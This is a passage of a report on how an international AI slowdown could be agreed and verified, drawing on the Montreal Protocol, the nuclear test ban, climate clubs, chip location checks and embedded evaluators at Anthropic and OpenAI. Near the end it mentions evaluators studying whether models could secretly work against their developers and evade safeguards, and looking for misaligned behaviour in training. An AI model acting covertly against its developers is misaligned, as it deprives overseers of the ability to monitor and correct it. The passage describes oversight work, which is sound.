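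Trade limits helped to bring in the rest. The protocol required its members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them. An outsider therefore lost more trade as more countries joined. In the ten-country example, a country gains 1.5 by staying outside. Suppose each member's trade limits reduce that gain by 0.25. With four members, an outsider loses 1 and still prefers to stay out. With seven, it loses 1.75 and does better by joining, so the eighth, ninth and tenth countries join too. An entry-into-force clause that required seven members would bring this treaty into force once the remaining countries would do better by joining.

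Members also encouraged developing countries to join by giving them an extra ten years to comply and agreeing in 1990 to create a fund to cover their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. However, the protocol had advantages that an AI slowdown lacks. For example, chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a company that delays a model may have nothing to sell in its place.

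The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated it. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force, because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

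Naming the 44 countries gave each one a veto over the test ban. If each had been 95 percent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10 percent. The negotiators chose the list because a test ban without the countries able to build nuclear weapons would have had little value. But many of the 44 had no weapons programme, and a shorter list would have given fewer countries a veto while still covering the main dangers.

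The treaty has had some effect even without entering into force. Most nuclear-armed countries have observed moratoriums on test explosions, and North Korea is the only country to have announced a nuclear test since 1998. Countries may follow a norm that they will not make legally binding, particularly if they have little need to break it. AI developers expect to gain much more from their next training run than most nuclear powers expect from another test.

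A requirement based on shares of computing power would bring an AI treaty between governments closer to the Montreal Protocol. It could ensure that the United States and China both took part without giving small countries a veto. Cheaper training would let more countries reach the frontier, so the negotiators would have to update the required share or add countries as they became capable.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

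The economist William Nordhaus proposed building an agreement around such penalties. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from countries that stay out, not just on goods whose production causes pollution. This makes the penalty simple to calculate and reserves the benefit of tariff-free trade for members.

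Nordhaus modelled 15 regions and found that without penalties, only agreements to do very little were stable. Small tariffs on non-members could sustain a large club that cut emissions substantially. Deeper cuts required higher tariffs, and when cuts were very expensive, even large tariffs did not bring in every region.

An AI club could offer its members chips, access to one another's markets and shared safety research. It could also penalize countries that stay out, but a penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining ends it. American chip controls would therefore draw China into a club only if the United States relaxed them for members. Members must also be willing to keep penalizing outsiders, even though a tariff raises prices for their own consumers and a chip ban reduces their companies' sales. A club works best when its members together control something that outsiders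 badly need, as the countries in the chip supply chain do.

### Why verification gets harder with numbers

A party that promises to slow down if others do needs to know whether they have. This is harder in a large group, even if every member is very reliable. If each of *n* parties independently has a 98 percent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98*ⁿ*.

| Parties | Chance that all comply | Chance that no more than one breaks the agreement | Checks needed if each party inspects every other |
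|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | More than 99.9% | 2 |
| 5 | 90% | 99.6% | 20 |
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 90 |
| 20 | 67% | 94% | 380 |

If an agreement collapsed at the first violation, it would last about 25 years on average between two parties but only three years among twenty. An agreement that could survive one violation would last much longer, but this is only possible if a single violator cannot defeat the goal.

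The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of parties. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing each honest party, they will accuse at least one of twenty honest parties in about a third of years. Parties whose promises depend on one another could then abandon an agreement that nobody had broken. It helps if the parties agree in advance on how to investigate an accusation before anyone responds to it.

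A shared inspector reduces the number of checks among twenty parties that would otherwise all check one another from 380 to 20. Each party also has to reveal its secrets to one inspector instead of 19 competitors. But the parties have to agree on whom to trust, which may be easier for five American companies than for the governments of the United States and China.

### What outsiders can check today

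The employees' letter of July 2026, as quoted in Fortune, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace progress across the frontier. Some of the technical components exist, but no organisation has combined them into a system for verifying a slowdown.

| Means | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it can use | In use |
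| Sales and customs records for chips | How many advanced chips a buyer received | Records exist, but no shared international register |
| Location checks on chips | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Early products, mostly voluntary |
| Inspections of data centres | The number and type of chips, how they are connected, and what the logs record | No international inspectorate for AI |
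| Records of training runs | That a run used the computing power and methods its developer declared | Research |
| Embedded evaluators | What a company trains, how it uses its models, and whether it follows its own rules | Under way at Anthropic; narrower pilots at OpenAI |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away, because light could not have travelled further and back in that time. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Such a check can confirm that a chip is still in the country that bought it, but it can't show what the chip is doing.

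In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and that developers keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched a declared run. If an undeclared run used 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from that run. Inspectors would therefore not need to visit every chip, but they would need chips that save the snapshots and a complete list of chips to sample from.

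Governments can build verification systems before they agree on any limits. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network has about 300 stations around the world and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, but countries already know that a large test would be hard to hide. IFP recommends a similar order for AI. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

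### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. They can see what satellites and chips can't show, such as which model a team used for its research.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

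Evaluators inside an AI company can look for evidence themselves and decide which questions to ask. This is a considerable advance on METR's earlier work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined redacted and unredacted drafts of a report that Anthropic had written about its own models, and had to take many of the company's claims on trust.

With this access, METR could check both of Anthropic's promises to slow down without having to judge whether a model is safe. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues while the company delays pretraining its next model, so an evaluator would have to look at the size and purpose of each run to confirm the delay. For the 14-day wait, an evaluator could compare the date a model finished training with records of which projects used it.

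A promise to wait until a model is safe is closer to what people want than a promise to wait until a certain date, but it is harder to verify because safety is hard to judge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said the tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

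OpenAI's evaluators have less access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.
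- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but criticises the limits on their access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so none could confirm that the company was keeping a promise to slow down. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who know the company well but are in a dispute with it, made similar criticisms.

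Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they check. Before METR's team arrived, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have good reason to trust METR more than Accenture.

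Anthropic's rivals therefore could not yet easily meet its condition that other developers slow down "in a verifiable manner". Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have promised in the White House accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord lets them give it much less access than METR has at Anthropic.
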